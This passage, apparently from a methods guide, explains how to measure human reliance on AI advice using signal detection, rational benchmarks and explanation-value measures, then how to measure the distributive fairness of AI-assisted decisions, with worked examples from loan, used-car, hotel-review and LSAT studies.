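Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. For the reviewer, *z*(86%) is 1.068 and *z*(70%) is 0.524, so her sensitivity is about 0.54 and her criterion is −0.80. A sensitivity of 0 would mean no discernment. Her negative criterion means she leans towards following the AI. Some papers, such as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), express the criterion as a likelihood ratio instead, so a study should state which version it uses.

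People with the reviewer's sensitivity can reach quite different accuracies, depending on their criterion:

| Criterion | Correct recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no leaning) | 61% | 39% | 61% |
| −0.80 (the reviewer) | 86% | 70% | 69% |
| −1.50 (follows readily) | 96% | 89% | 71% |

An explanation that moved people from the top row to the bottom row would raise accuracy by ten points without improving their judgement of the advice. The percentage gap would shrink from more than 20 points to 7, which could look like a loss of discernment, but sensitivity would stay the same if the two bell curves have the same width. A single pair of rates is not enough to test that assumption, so it is safest to report the rates alongside *d′*.

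Sensitivity is hard to estimate for one person who sees few wrong recommendations. If a participant follows all of them, *f* is 100% and *z*(*f*) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of recommendations followed and 1 to the total, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. But the correction can make participants look discerning when they aren't. Suppose a participant sees 12 correct recommendations and 4 wrong ones and follows all 16. The corrected rates are 12.5 ÷ 13 (96%) and 4.5 ÷ 5 (90%), which gives a sensitivity of 0.49, nearly as high as the reviewer's. Fitting one statistical model to all participants' decisions avoids correcting each person's rates separately. For example, researchers can fit a logistic regression that predicts adherence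 and use the interaction between explanation and correctness to test whether explanations improved discernment.

Like the other measures based on final decisions, *d′* includes agreement that would have occurred without the advice. The reviewer's initial answers alone give a sensitivity of 0.37, so her knowledge of lending accounts for much of the 0.54. In a two-stage study, researchers can restrict the calculation to initial disagreements, where her sensitivity is 0.51. In a one-stage study, a difference in sensitivity between randomly assigned groups is still informative.

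### An experiment on used-car prices

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the two effects can be separated. The researchers asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the cars in 16 listings were reasonably priced or overpriced. Three automotive experts had set the correct answers. Participants saw each car's photographs and specifications together with a recommendation from GPT-5.1, a language model, which was right in 12 of the 16 cases. They did not make an initial decision before seeing the recommendation.

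The researchers assigned 60 people to each of four groups. Two groups also saw a short explanation written by the model, and two did not. Within each pair, one group saw only the overall recommendation, while the other also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Combining the groups with and without explanations gives these results:

| | No explanation | With explanation |
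|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Accuracy (reconstructed) | 62.4% | 65.4% |

The rise in adherence to correct advice was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the fall in corrective overriding was not (p = 0.52).

The accuracy gain follows from the two rates. Three quarters of the recommendations were correct, so following those 4.7 points more often raised accuracy by 3.5 points. The other quarter were wrong, and overriding those 2.3 points less often lowered it by 0.6 points. The net gain is 2.9 points, as the researchers report.

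Most of the accuracy gain came from people following the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Adherence to all recommendations rose from about 67.4% to 71.5%. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, that increase would have added 2.1 points of accuracy even if adherence to correct and wrong advice had risen equally. The remaining 0.9 points came from a slightly wider gap between adherence to correct and to wrong advice. In signal detection terms, sensitivity rose from about 0.27 to 0.35 and the criterion moved from −0.39 to −0.49. The test of whether explanations affected adherence to correct and wrong advice differently was far from significant (p ≈ 0.4).

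Mishra and colleagues count the gain in accuracy as support for their preregistered hypothesis that explanations increase "appropriate reliance", which they defined as the accuracy of the final decision. They warn, however, against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct from wrong advice. The gain is also uncertain. It was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.025), but the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if it was at least 3.7 points.

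The experiment also does not show that explanations left error detection unchanged. Each participant saw only four wrong recommendations, drawn from a pool of 16. The reported confidence interval allows for a corrective override rate of roughly 32% to 44% with explanations, compared with 40% without them. Explanations could therefore have made people noticeably worse at catching errors, or somewhat better.

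Everyone saw the AI's advice, so the experiment also cannot show how well people would have judged the prices without it. Participants were less accurate than the AI in all four groups, scoring between 61.8% and 66.9%. Overall, they overrode 30.5% of its recommendations, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

The wording of the explanations may have limited what people could learn from them. The researchers had the model generate a one- or two-sentence argument for its verdict, and did not allow explanations of the overall recommendation to mention any conflict between the photographs and the specifications. Explanations that listed reasons for doubt might have worked differently.

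Showing the separate conclusions had a clearer downside when the photographs and the specifications led the model to the same conclusion. Adherence to correct recommendations rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, but corrective overriding fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Accuracy in these cases still rose by 3.8 points. Had people increased their adherence by the same amount at random, accuracy would have risen by 5 points, so they made slightly worse use of the advice than that. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two conclusions agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that a recommendation was correct, although participants seem to have treated it as evidence.

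### Other experiments on explanations and discernment

In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, a starker case, explanations raised adherence but not accuracy. The paper doesn't report the rates of adherence to correct and wrong advice, but they can be calculated from its figures. The table compares them with the used-car results and with results for two types of explanation from the earlier experiment on professors and teachers, using figures from Schoeffer and colleagues. Each cell gives the result without explanations, then with them.

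| Explanation | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars: short text | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% | 62% → 65% | 0.27 → 0.35 |
| Loans: scripted chat | 76% → 90% | 70% → 87% | 62% → 67% | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| Loans: language-model chat | 76% → 87% | 70% → 93% | 62% → 63% | 0.17 → −0.37 |
| Occupations: job-related words | 67% → 66% | 50% → 55% | 60% → 57% | 0.43 → 0.28 |
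| Occupations: gendered words | 67% → 63% | 50% → 48% | 60% → 58% | 0.43 → 0.37 |

The loan rates could be off by about two points because the published averages are rounded. The sensitivities are calculated from group averages and can differ from the average of individual sensitivities, so small differences between rows mean little.

In both loan groups, adherence was 15 points higher than in the control group. If participants had increased their adherence by that much without regard to whether the recommendations were correct, accuracy would have risen by 6 points. With the scripted chat assistant, accuracy rose by nearly that much, 5 points, and sensitivity did not change. With the language model, accuracy rose by only 1 point because participants followed wrong recommendations even more often than correct ones.

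The measures based on initial disagreements show the same pattern. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, those with the language model kept their own answer only 11% of the time on average, compared with 57% in the control group and 29% in the dashboard group. Both differences were significant. A typical participant in the language-model group spent 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 in the control group, so haste probably doesn't explain the result. The language-model group was also worse than the groups with other explanations at naming the features that most influenced the AI's recommendations. He and colleagues suspect that fluent conversation gave people an illusion of understanding. That would fit the results, but the experiment did not test it directly, and each participant saw only three wrong recommendations.

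Other studies have found that people followed more of the AI's advice without getting better at judging it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot experiment on loans in which some of the 121 participants saw the profit or loss that the AI expected from each option. These participants tended to follow more recommendations, especially wrong ones. A 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020), people could partly tell when the AI was right, but explanations made no significant difference to this ability.

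People can have low sensitivity without adhering to advice too much. *Beyond AI advice* pools ten datasets on AI advice, covering tasks such as medical diagnosis, detecting fake videos and predicting re-arrest. When the advice contradicted people's own answer, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These averages imply a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6, which means people were reluctant to change their answers.

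The same paper proposes that a person and the AI instead decide independently, and that a second person break any tie without seeing the AI's answer. This was 4.5 points more accurate on average than giving people advice. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. Their sensitivity was therefore about 0.5, hardly better than for people who received advice. Most of the improvement in these cases seems to come from siding with the AI more often, not from spotting its errors better.

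### What the meta-analyses can and cannot settle

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that puts the results of 106 experiments on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, but when the people were better than the AI, the combination did better than the people alone.

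Much of this pattern would appear if people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice. People who follow most of a stronger AI's advice, and override the rest almost at random, will usually score between their own accuracy and the AI's. But the averages can't confirm this explanation because they measure performance, not how often people followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice.

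A follow-up on generative AI found a similar pattern in almost entirely different studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each step, so coding errors are a real possibility.

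This follow-up also found that the advantage over people alone was larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This does not establish that explanations help people judge advice, because the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory. Even if explanations did cause the larger advantage, people could have gained it by following a strong AI more often, without judging its advice any better.

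A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues addressed explanations more directly by comparing them with recommendations alone. According to Mishra and colleagues, it found that AI assistance improved performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. This is better evidence about accuracy, but it does not show whether adherence or discernment changed.

### Explanations that make wrong answers look different

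Some explanations do seem to help people tell right advice from wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when its explanations contained visible inconsistencies. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on correct ones. The highlighted maze routes in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues worked similarly, because a wrong recommendation always came with a route that passed through a wall.

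These explanations gave people information that differed between correct and wrong answers, which the used-car explanations may not have done. Suppose inconsistencies appear in 40% of explanations for wrong answers and 10% of explanations for correct ones. Someone who rejects every answer with an inconsistency and accepts the rest will follow 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, a sensitivity of about 1.0. If inconsistencies appear in 25% of explanations in both cases, the same person will follow 75% of both, and sensitivity is zero. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can count such cues in their materials to find out whether an explanation could help people catch errors at all.

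## How much reliance would have been right?

The loan reviewer in the 100-case example was right 69% of the time. She would have matched the AI's 70% by following every recommendation, so she seems to have relied on it too little. But 21 of her 31 errors came from following wrong recommendations and only 10 from overriding correct ones, so she also seems to have relied on it too much.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out the same contradiction in published studies. They attribute it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. They propose comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

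### The objection to judging by hindsight

As the re-arrest example showed, following every recommendation can be the best strategy even though some prove wrong. Under the usual definition, following any of the wrong ones counts as over-reliance, even though the person could not have known which ones to override.

The usual definition also does not distinguish between two problems that need different remedies. A reviewer may not know how often the AI is right overall, which the bank could fix by telling her. Or she may know this but be unable to tell which recommendations to accept. She would then need better information about each case or a stronger incentive to study it.

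The third objection is that counting errors ignores how much each one matters. If the AI's answer has a 48% chance of being right and the reviewer's has a 52% chance, following the AI lowers her expected accuracy by 4 percentage points. If the chances are 10% and 90%, the reduction is 80 points. When the advice turns out to be wrong, the usual definition treats following it as equally bad in both cases.

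### Splitting the loss in two

Guo and colleagues treat each final decision as a choice between two answers, the person's own and the AI's. The table shows their measures for the reviewer, assuming for now that the rational decision-maker can tell every case apart. Each score is the number of correct decisions out of 100.

| Measure | Definition | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | Probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two answers differ | 21 ÷ 40 = 52.5% |
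| Rational baseline | Score from always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer, whichever is higher | 70 |
| Rational benchmark | Score of a rational decision-maker who chooses between the two answers case by case | 85 |
| Appropriate reliance level | Reliance level of that rational decision-maker | 25 ÷ 40 = 62.5% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Best possible score at the person's own reliance level | 81 |
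| Observed score | What the person achieved | 69 |
| Reliance loss | (Benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) | 4 ÷ 15 = 27% |
| Discrimination loss | (Mis-reliant benchmark − observed score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) | 12 ÷ 15 = 80% |

The reliance level equals the switch fraction for this reviewer, but the standard of comparison is new. She and the AI were both right at first in 45 cases and disagreed in 40. A rational decision-maker who could tell every case apart would choose the right answer in all 40 disagreements, which gives a benchmark of 85.

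The reviewer chose the AI's answer in 21 disagreements. If she had picked the best 21, the AI would have been right in all of them, and her own answer would have been right in 15 of the other 19. She would then have made 45 + 21 + 15 = 81 correct decisions. She lost 4 correct decisions by following the AI too rarely and 12 by following it in the wrong cases. The two losses add up to more than 100% because her score was below the baseline.

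By this standard, she under-relied on the AI even though she followed 70% of its wrong recommendations. Urging her to follow more advice would address only the smaller loss.

### The right level depends on the information

No real reviewer could score 85, because that would require knowing which answer was right in every disagreement. The figure is an upper bound on what someone could achieve by choosing between the two answers. A rational decision-maker with less information would score lower and might rely on the AI at a different rate.

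At the other extreme, suppose the only available signal is that the two answers differ. The AI is right in 25 of the 40 disagreements, so a rational decision-maker would follow it every time and score 70. The benchmark then equals the baseline, and neither loss can be calculated because both formulas divide by zero.

Between these extremes, suppose the bank can sort the disagreements into 20 routine applications, where the AI is right 17 times, and 20 unusual ones, where it is right 8 times. A rational decision-maker would follow the AI only on the routine applications.

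| What the rational decision-maker can tell | Appropriate reliance level | Benchmark | Best score at 52.5% reliance | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case apart | 62.5% | 85 | 81 | Under-reliance |
| Routine from unusual applications | 50% | 74 | 73.8 | Slight over-reliance |
| Only that the answers differ | 100% | 70 | 65.25 | Under-reliance |

The reviewer's decisions are identical in all three rows, but the diagnosis changes twice. A claim that people relied on an AI too much is therefore incomplete unless the researcher says what information the benchmark used. (Her actual 69 is above the 65.25 in the bottom row, so either she knew something more about the cases or she was lucky.)

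The appropriate level of reliance also depends on the costs of errors. Suppose the AI recommends refusing all 20 unusual applicants, and approving someone who defaults costs three times as much as refusing someone who would repay. Refusing an applicant is then the better choice when the chance of default is above 25%, and for these applicants it is 40%. The rational decision-maker should now follow the AI on the unusual applications as well, so the appropriate level rises from 50% to 100%.

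### Hotel reviews: little to gain from choosing

Guo and colleagues reanalysed several published experiments. In one of them, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people recruited online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers invented the fakes. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. The AI classified 87% of the reviews correctly.

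| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| AI's recommendation | 61.9% |
| Recommendation and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Recommendation and words shaded by importance | 72.5% |
| Recommendation and a statement that the AI is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan also measured "trust", defined as how often participants followed the AI. With the shaded words, participants followed 78.7% of recommendations. Applying the method from the previous section gives about 79% for correct recommendations and 74% for wrong ones. If participants had followed the same share of both, they would still have been right about 71% of the time, so their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones added little to their 72.5% accuracy.

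The experiment also included a placebo explanation that shaded words at random. Participants followed 73.4% of recommendations with random shading, significantly fewer than with real shading. But *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), a later reanalysis, estimates the gain in accuracy over the recommendation alone at 7 percentage points for random shading and 10 for real shading. Random shading carries no information about whether a review is fake, so much of the benefit of real shading may have come from making people readier to follow a strong AI.

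In the 2024 reanalysis, the AI alone outscored participants in every explanation condition. It also outscored the mis-reliant benchmark, which means that participants followed the AI so seldom that, at that rate, they would have scored below it even if they had chosen the best cases to follow it on. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the AI's score. This is unsurprising, because unaided participants were right about half the time and the AI was wrong on only 13 reviews in 100. If participants were right on half of those 13, choosing perfectly between the two answers would add only six or seven points.

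Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance. It could show whether explanations brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but it left people little room to exceed that accuracy. Researchers can detect this problem in a pilot study by comparing the baseline with the benchmark before they test any explanation.

### Law-school questions: accepting the wrong advice

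In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) designed their experiments to leave more room for improvement. In one experiment, participants answered 20 four-option logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 65% of the questions, and people in a pilot study were right on 67%. If the AI's mistakes were independent of a person's, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of questions.

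About 100 people took part in each condition. One group worked alone, and the others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some of these groups also saw an argument for the recommended answer, either by itself, with an argument for the AI's second choice, or with that second argument only when the AI's confidence was low. The researchers based the arguments for correct answers on a preparation book and wrote similar ones for the wrong options, so wrong recommendations also came with plausible arguments.

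All groups with AI help achieved complementary performance. Participants who saw only the recommendation and its confidence scored about 20% higher, in relative terms, than those who worked alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores further. An argument for the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, which Bansal and colleagues interpreted as over-reliance.

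The reanalysis also found that participants followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this lowered their accuracy only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. The mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational benchmark in every condition, so participants could have recovered nearly all the lost accuracy by following the AI just as often but choosing perfectly when to do so. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people tell which recommendations are likely to be right, instead of trying to raise or lower their overall trust in the AI.

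That advice fits the materials, since the arguments were persuasive for both right and wrong answers and gave participants little basis for telling the answers apart. The size of the discrimination loss is less certain. A benchmark that distinguishes all 20 questions effectively includes the answer key, so some of the loss may have been unavoidable for any participant. However, the same pattern appeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with a benchmark based on less detailed information.

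### Can an explanation tell a rational person anything?

Suppose a loan officer sees an applicant's file, a recommendation to refuse the loan, and an explanation that cites the applicant's debts. The software derived the explanation from the file and the recommendation, which the officer can already see. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that such an explanation cannot improve the decisions of a fully informed rational agent.

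Let *R* be the best achievable expected score with the information in brackets. If *X* is the file, *Ŷ* the recommendation and *Z* an explanation calculated from them, then

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal cannot add information to it. If the file contains everything the AI used, then *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*) = *R*(*X*), so the recommendation is redundant too.

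The result assumes a fully informed agent who knows how every combination of details in a file relates to repayment, which no loan officer does. The result also assumes that the officer sees everything that went into the explanation. If the explanation mentions a missed payment that isn't on her screen, it gives even a rational agent new information.

The result implies that an explanation of information already on the screen can help real people only by making up for something they fail to do themselves. Some people learn too little from the file, and an explanation may make the relevant pattern easier to find, as the highlighted maze routes did in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Others form sound beliefs but choose the wrong action, such as refusing an applicant they rightly expect to repay.

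Guo and colleagues therefore recommend estimating three values. Suppose half of a bank's applicants would repay, and officers who made the best possible use of the files would decide correctly 80% of the time. Officers who see recommendations decide correctly for 69% of the applicants who would repay and 69% of those who would not. Adding explanations raises their accuracy to 72%.

| Value | Comparison | Result |
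|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | Best use of the files, compared with the best single answer for everyone | 80 − 50 = 30 points |
| Human-complementary | Best use of the files, compared with the best use of officers' decisions without explanations | 80 − 69 = 11 points |
| Behavioural | Officers' accuracy with explanations, compared with their accuracy without them | 72 − 69 = 3 points |

The theoretic value shows whether using information can improve decisions in the task, and it is the same for every explanation. The human-complementary value shows how much of that potential improvement officers have left unused. The behavioural value is the ordinary treatment effect, which can now be compared with the gain that was possible. A gain of three points is small if 30 were possible, but more respectable if only 11 were.

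Researchers can also ask how much a rational agent would gain from seeing the explanation in addition to people's existing decisions. In the two product-review tasks in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, such an agent would have gained almost nothing from most explanations, and the explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted this failure, but they already knew the results. A prediction made before collecting data would be a stronger test.

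They also dispute Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation must let people verify the AI's answer. Information that reveals little about the answer, such as a warning that the model is unreliable, may still help people make better use of what they know. That is possible in principle, but the random shading shows that a gain in accuracy alone does not prove that people used information better.

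### Explanations that show what people have missed

The same research group has tried to design explanations around this idea. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes drawing attention to information that the AI's predictions reflect but people's decisions do not. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns this proposal into a method called ILIV-SHAP. Unlike ordinary SHAP, it shows how much each feature contributed to the value the prediction adds beyond people's own decisions.

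The researchers tested it on 421 people who estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants first priced all 12 alone, then revised their estimates with an AI's help. They saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values. One AI used all six features, with some noise added. The other used only the four that participants could understand. The two AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

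With the AI that used all six features, participants' average error fell by 6.9 percentage points when they saw SHAP values with the new highlights. It fell by 5.9 points with SHAP values alone and by 6.0 with no explanation, so SHAP values alone did not help. With the other AI, the highlighted version reduced the error by only 5.3 points, presumably because that AI used less information that participants lacked.

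This result shows that two equally accurate AIs can differ in how much they help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point in theory, arguing that the benefit of AI assistance depends on the joint value of the AI's and the person's information. But the house-price experiment is only a proof of concept, as its authors acknowledge, because they created the gap in people's knowledge by disguising two features. The highlights may also have led participants to move closer to the AI's estimate in general, without making them better at judging when to do so.

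### Difficulties in estimating the benchmark

To work out the best response to a signal, researchers need to see what usually happens when it appears. This is difficult when every case is unique, as with hotel reviews. Suppose 20 applicants have different files and a coin toss decides who repays. A benchmark calculated from those 20 outcomes would match each file to its result and score 100%, although nobody could score better than 50% on average with new applicants. Because of this *overfitting*, such a benchmark is only an upper bound.

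Researchers can get a lower bound by *discretisation*, which means grouping similar cases and telling the rational decision-maker only which group each case belongs to. The split between routine and unusual applications was a simple example. Using too few groups leaves out information that people could use, while using too many makes the benchmark overfit again. Guo and colleagues choose the number of groups by learning the best responses on part of the data and testing them on the rest. Their main reanalyses use the upper bound, and they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

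A grouped benchmark can also fall below what people could achieve, because participants who read complete files have more information than a benchmark that uses only each case's group. *Explanations are a Means to an End* therefore recommends showing participants the same simplified information that the benchmark uses. This makes the comparison valid but may make a realistic task artificial.

The approach also needs initial decisions, which neither Lai and Tan nor Bansal and colleagues collected from participants who received advice. The reanalysis instead treats a person's own answer as a random draw from the answers unaided people give to that question. This can badly misjudge an individual's reliance. Suppose half of unaided people would choose the AI's answer to each question, and a participant ignores the AI. When a randomly drawn unaided answer differs from the AI's, this participant's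 answer will still match the AI's half the time. The participant's reliance level would appear to be 50% instead of zero, and they would seem to be accepting advice on arbitrary questions. This could explain some of the discrimination loss in the LSAT experiment.

A new study can avoid the problem by having participants complete all the cases alone and then again with the AI, as in the house-price experiment, though this roughly doubles the work.

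Finally, the benchmark allows only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's. If a reviewer estimates the chance of default at 30%, the AI estimates 50% and the true chance is 40%, the average of their estimates is better than either. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not suit such estimates, although they also apply it to the probabilities in the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues. Even with yes-or-no answers, the restriction can hide a benefit of explanations. The loan reviewer and the AI were both wrong about 15 applicants, and the benchmark counts all 15 as unavoidable errors. But a reviewer who notices a flaw in the AI's explanation might realise that she has made the same mistake and change her answer.

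### Why the simpler counts are still worth reporting

On a yes-or-no task with equal error costs, a benchmark that distinguishes every case only regroups the simpler error counts. The reviewer kept her own answer in 10 disagreements where the AI was right and switched in 6 where it was wrong. The difference between these counts, 4, is her reliance loss, measured in correct decisions. The other 12 errors, 6 of each kind, are her discrimination loss. This version of the benchmark therefore depends on hindsight as much as the definition it is meant to replace.

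Benchmarks with less information avoid that problem, but they depend on how the researcher groups the cases. Two teams could group the same applications differently and disagree about whether the reviewer relied on the AI too much. They would still agree that she switched to 15 of 25 correct recommendations and 6 of 15 wrong ones. RAIR and RSR are therefore easier to compare across studies, provided researchers also report how often each kind of disagreement occurred. These two measures are also enough for comparing randomised groups, but researchers still need a benchmark to claim that people relied on an AI too much or too little.

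## How is the distributive fairness of final decisions measured?

An employer can make equally accurate hiring decisions for two groups of applicants and still reject qualified people from one group three times as often as from the other. Measures of reliance and accuracy do not show this difference, so a study of fairness has to compare the groups directly.

Consider an employer who receives 200 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, 100 applicants are qualified and 100 are not. An AI recommends whom to accept:

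| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Unqualified applicants wrongly accepted | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Accepted in total | 120 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Errors in total | 40 | 40 |

The AI is right about 80% of the applicants in each group, but it is lenient towards A and strict towards B.

### Gaps in selection and in errors

The usual fairness formulas come from research on algorithms and take a model's prediction as input. When people decide with advice, the formulas have to use the final decision instead. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) explains that unless people follow every recommendation, their decisions may not meet a fairness requirement that the algorithm meets. For example, reviewers could receive even-handed advice but override it only when it favours group B, which would make their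 decisions unfair to that group.

Three gaps cover the most common definitions. Each is the rate in group B minus the rate in group A:

- selection-rate gap = P(accepted | B) − P(accepted | A)
- false-rejection gap = P(rejected | qualified, B) − P(rejected | qualified, A)
- false-acceptance gap = P(accepted | unqualified, B) − P(accepted | unqualified, A)

If the reviewers follow all the advice in the example, the gaps are −20, +20 and −20 percentage points.

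*Demographic parity* requires a selection-rate gap of zero between groups, whatever the applicants' qualifications. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that an employer could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages matched.

They propose two alternatives. *Equal opportunity* requires a false-rejection gap of zero, so that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in both groups, but places no requirement on how unqualified people are treated. *Equalised odds* requires both error-rate gaps to be zero, so accepting unqualified people from A more often than unqualified people from B also counts as unfair.

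Which error matters more depends on the decision. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of predicting which employees to fire. Here a false positive means firing someone who does good work, so a fairness criterion that leaves out false positives would not measure the main injustice.

More generally, naming errors in plain words avoids the confusion that "positive" and "negative" cause. In the parole experiment reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, denying parole counts as the positive decision. The false negative rate is therefore the share of re-offenders who receive parole, and the paper uses the gap in this rate to test equal opportunity. But Hardt and colleagues meant that criterion to protect people who merit the good outcome. In this experiment, those are the candidates who would not re-offend, so the matching measure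 is the gap in wrongful denials.

### What the signs show

Researchers often report only the size of a gap. An explanation that turned a 20-point gap against group B into a 20-point gap against group A would then seem to have had no effect.

The signs of the two error-rate gaps, read together, can indicate whether a group faces a stricter standard or less accurate decisions. In the applicant example, the signs are opposite (+20 and −20) because the AI applies a stricter standard to B. In an example from *Fairness Metrics* (2020), decisions wrongly reject 30% of qualified people in an orange group and 60% in a blue group, and wrongly accept 20% and 40% of the unqualified. Both gaps are positive (+30 and +20), so the decisions about the blue group are less accurate. Making reviewers more lenient towards B might help in the first example. In the second, more leniency towards the blue group would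 narrow the gap in wrongful rejections but widen the gap in wrongful acceptances.

These gaps, even taken together, cannot show why the groups fare differently. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on group, outcome and decision. Two procedures that people would judge very differently can produce identical gaps, so a claim about procedural fairness needs other evidence.

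### Why the criteria conflict when base rates differ

In the example, half of each group is qualified. Suppose instead that 60% of A and 40% of B are qualified. Perfect decisions would accept exactly those people, so both error-rate gaps would be zero, but the selection-rate gap would be −20 points. To accept 50% of each group, reviewers would have to reject some qualified people from A and accept some unqualified people from B.

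The conflict does not depend on perfect decisions. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *m* its false-rejection rate and *w* its false-acceptance rate. Then

selection rate = *q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*w*

If equalised odds holds, *m* and *w* are the same in both groups, and subtracting one selection rate from the other gives

selection-rate gap = (*q*<sub>B</sub> − *q*<sub>A</sub>)(1 − *m* − *w*)

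If both error rates are 20%, for example, the gap is −20 × 0.6 = −12 points. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if *m* and *w* add up to 100%, meaning qualified people are no more likely to be accepted than unqualified ones. When base rates differ, useful decisions cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds, so researchers have to choose which one to study.

The choice of measure depends partly on where the difference in base rates comes from. If group B has had worse schooling, equal error rates carry that disadvantage into the hiring decisions, and an employer may want to correct for it. Demographic parity fits this aim, although an employer can satisfy it without picking the most qualified people from B.

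### Four sets of decisions to compare

A gap in decisions made with AI advice could come from the AI, from the reviewers or from the way they use the advice. Separating these sources takes four sets of decisions on the same kinds of cases. The figures here are invented:

| Who decides | False-rejection gap (B − A) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +8 |
| AI alone | +20 |
| People with AI | +18 |
| People with AI and explanation | +14 |

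Adding an explanation to the AI's advice narrowed the gap by 4 points. Reviewers with explanations also had a smaller gap than the AI alone, which would give a company a reason to keep them rather than fully automate. But the gap was smallest when reviewers worked without AI. Leaving out the first row could make the explanation look like a success for fairness, even though qualified applicants from B would have been better off with no AI.

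*Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* points out that an algorithm that violates some fairness criterion may still lead to better outcomes than people deciding without it. According to *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021), the usual trade-offs between a model's fairness and its accuracy can also change when the decision-maker is biased. The apparent fairness of a model on its own therefore does not reliably predict the fairness of the resulting decisions.

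In a laboratory study, researchers can fill in the AI-alone row by scoring the recommendations directly, but this row is harder to obtain in the field. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 observations in an American child protection agency, where teams of social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult an algorithm's score from 1 to 20, which predicted the risk that the agency would later place the child in foster care. Basing decisions on the score alone was neither legal nor practical, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if the agency had done so, which requires more assumptions than a randomised comparison.

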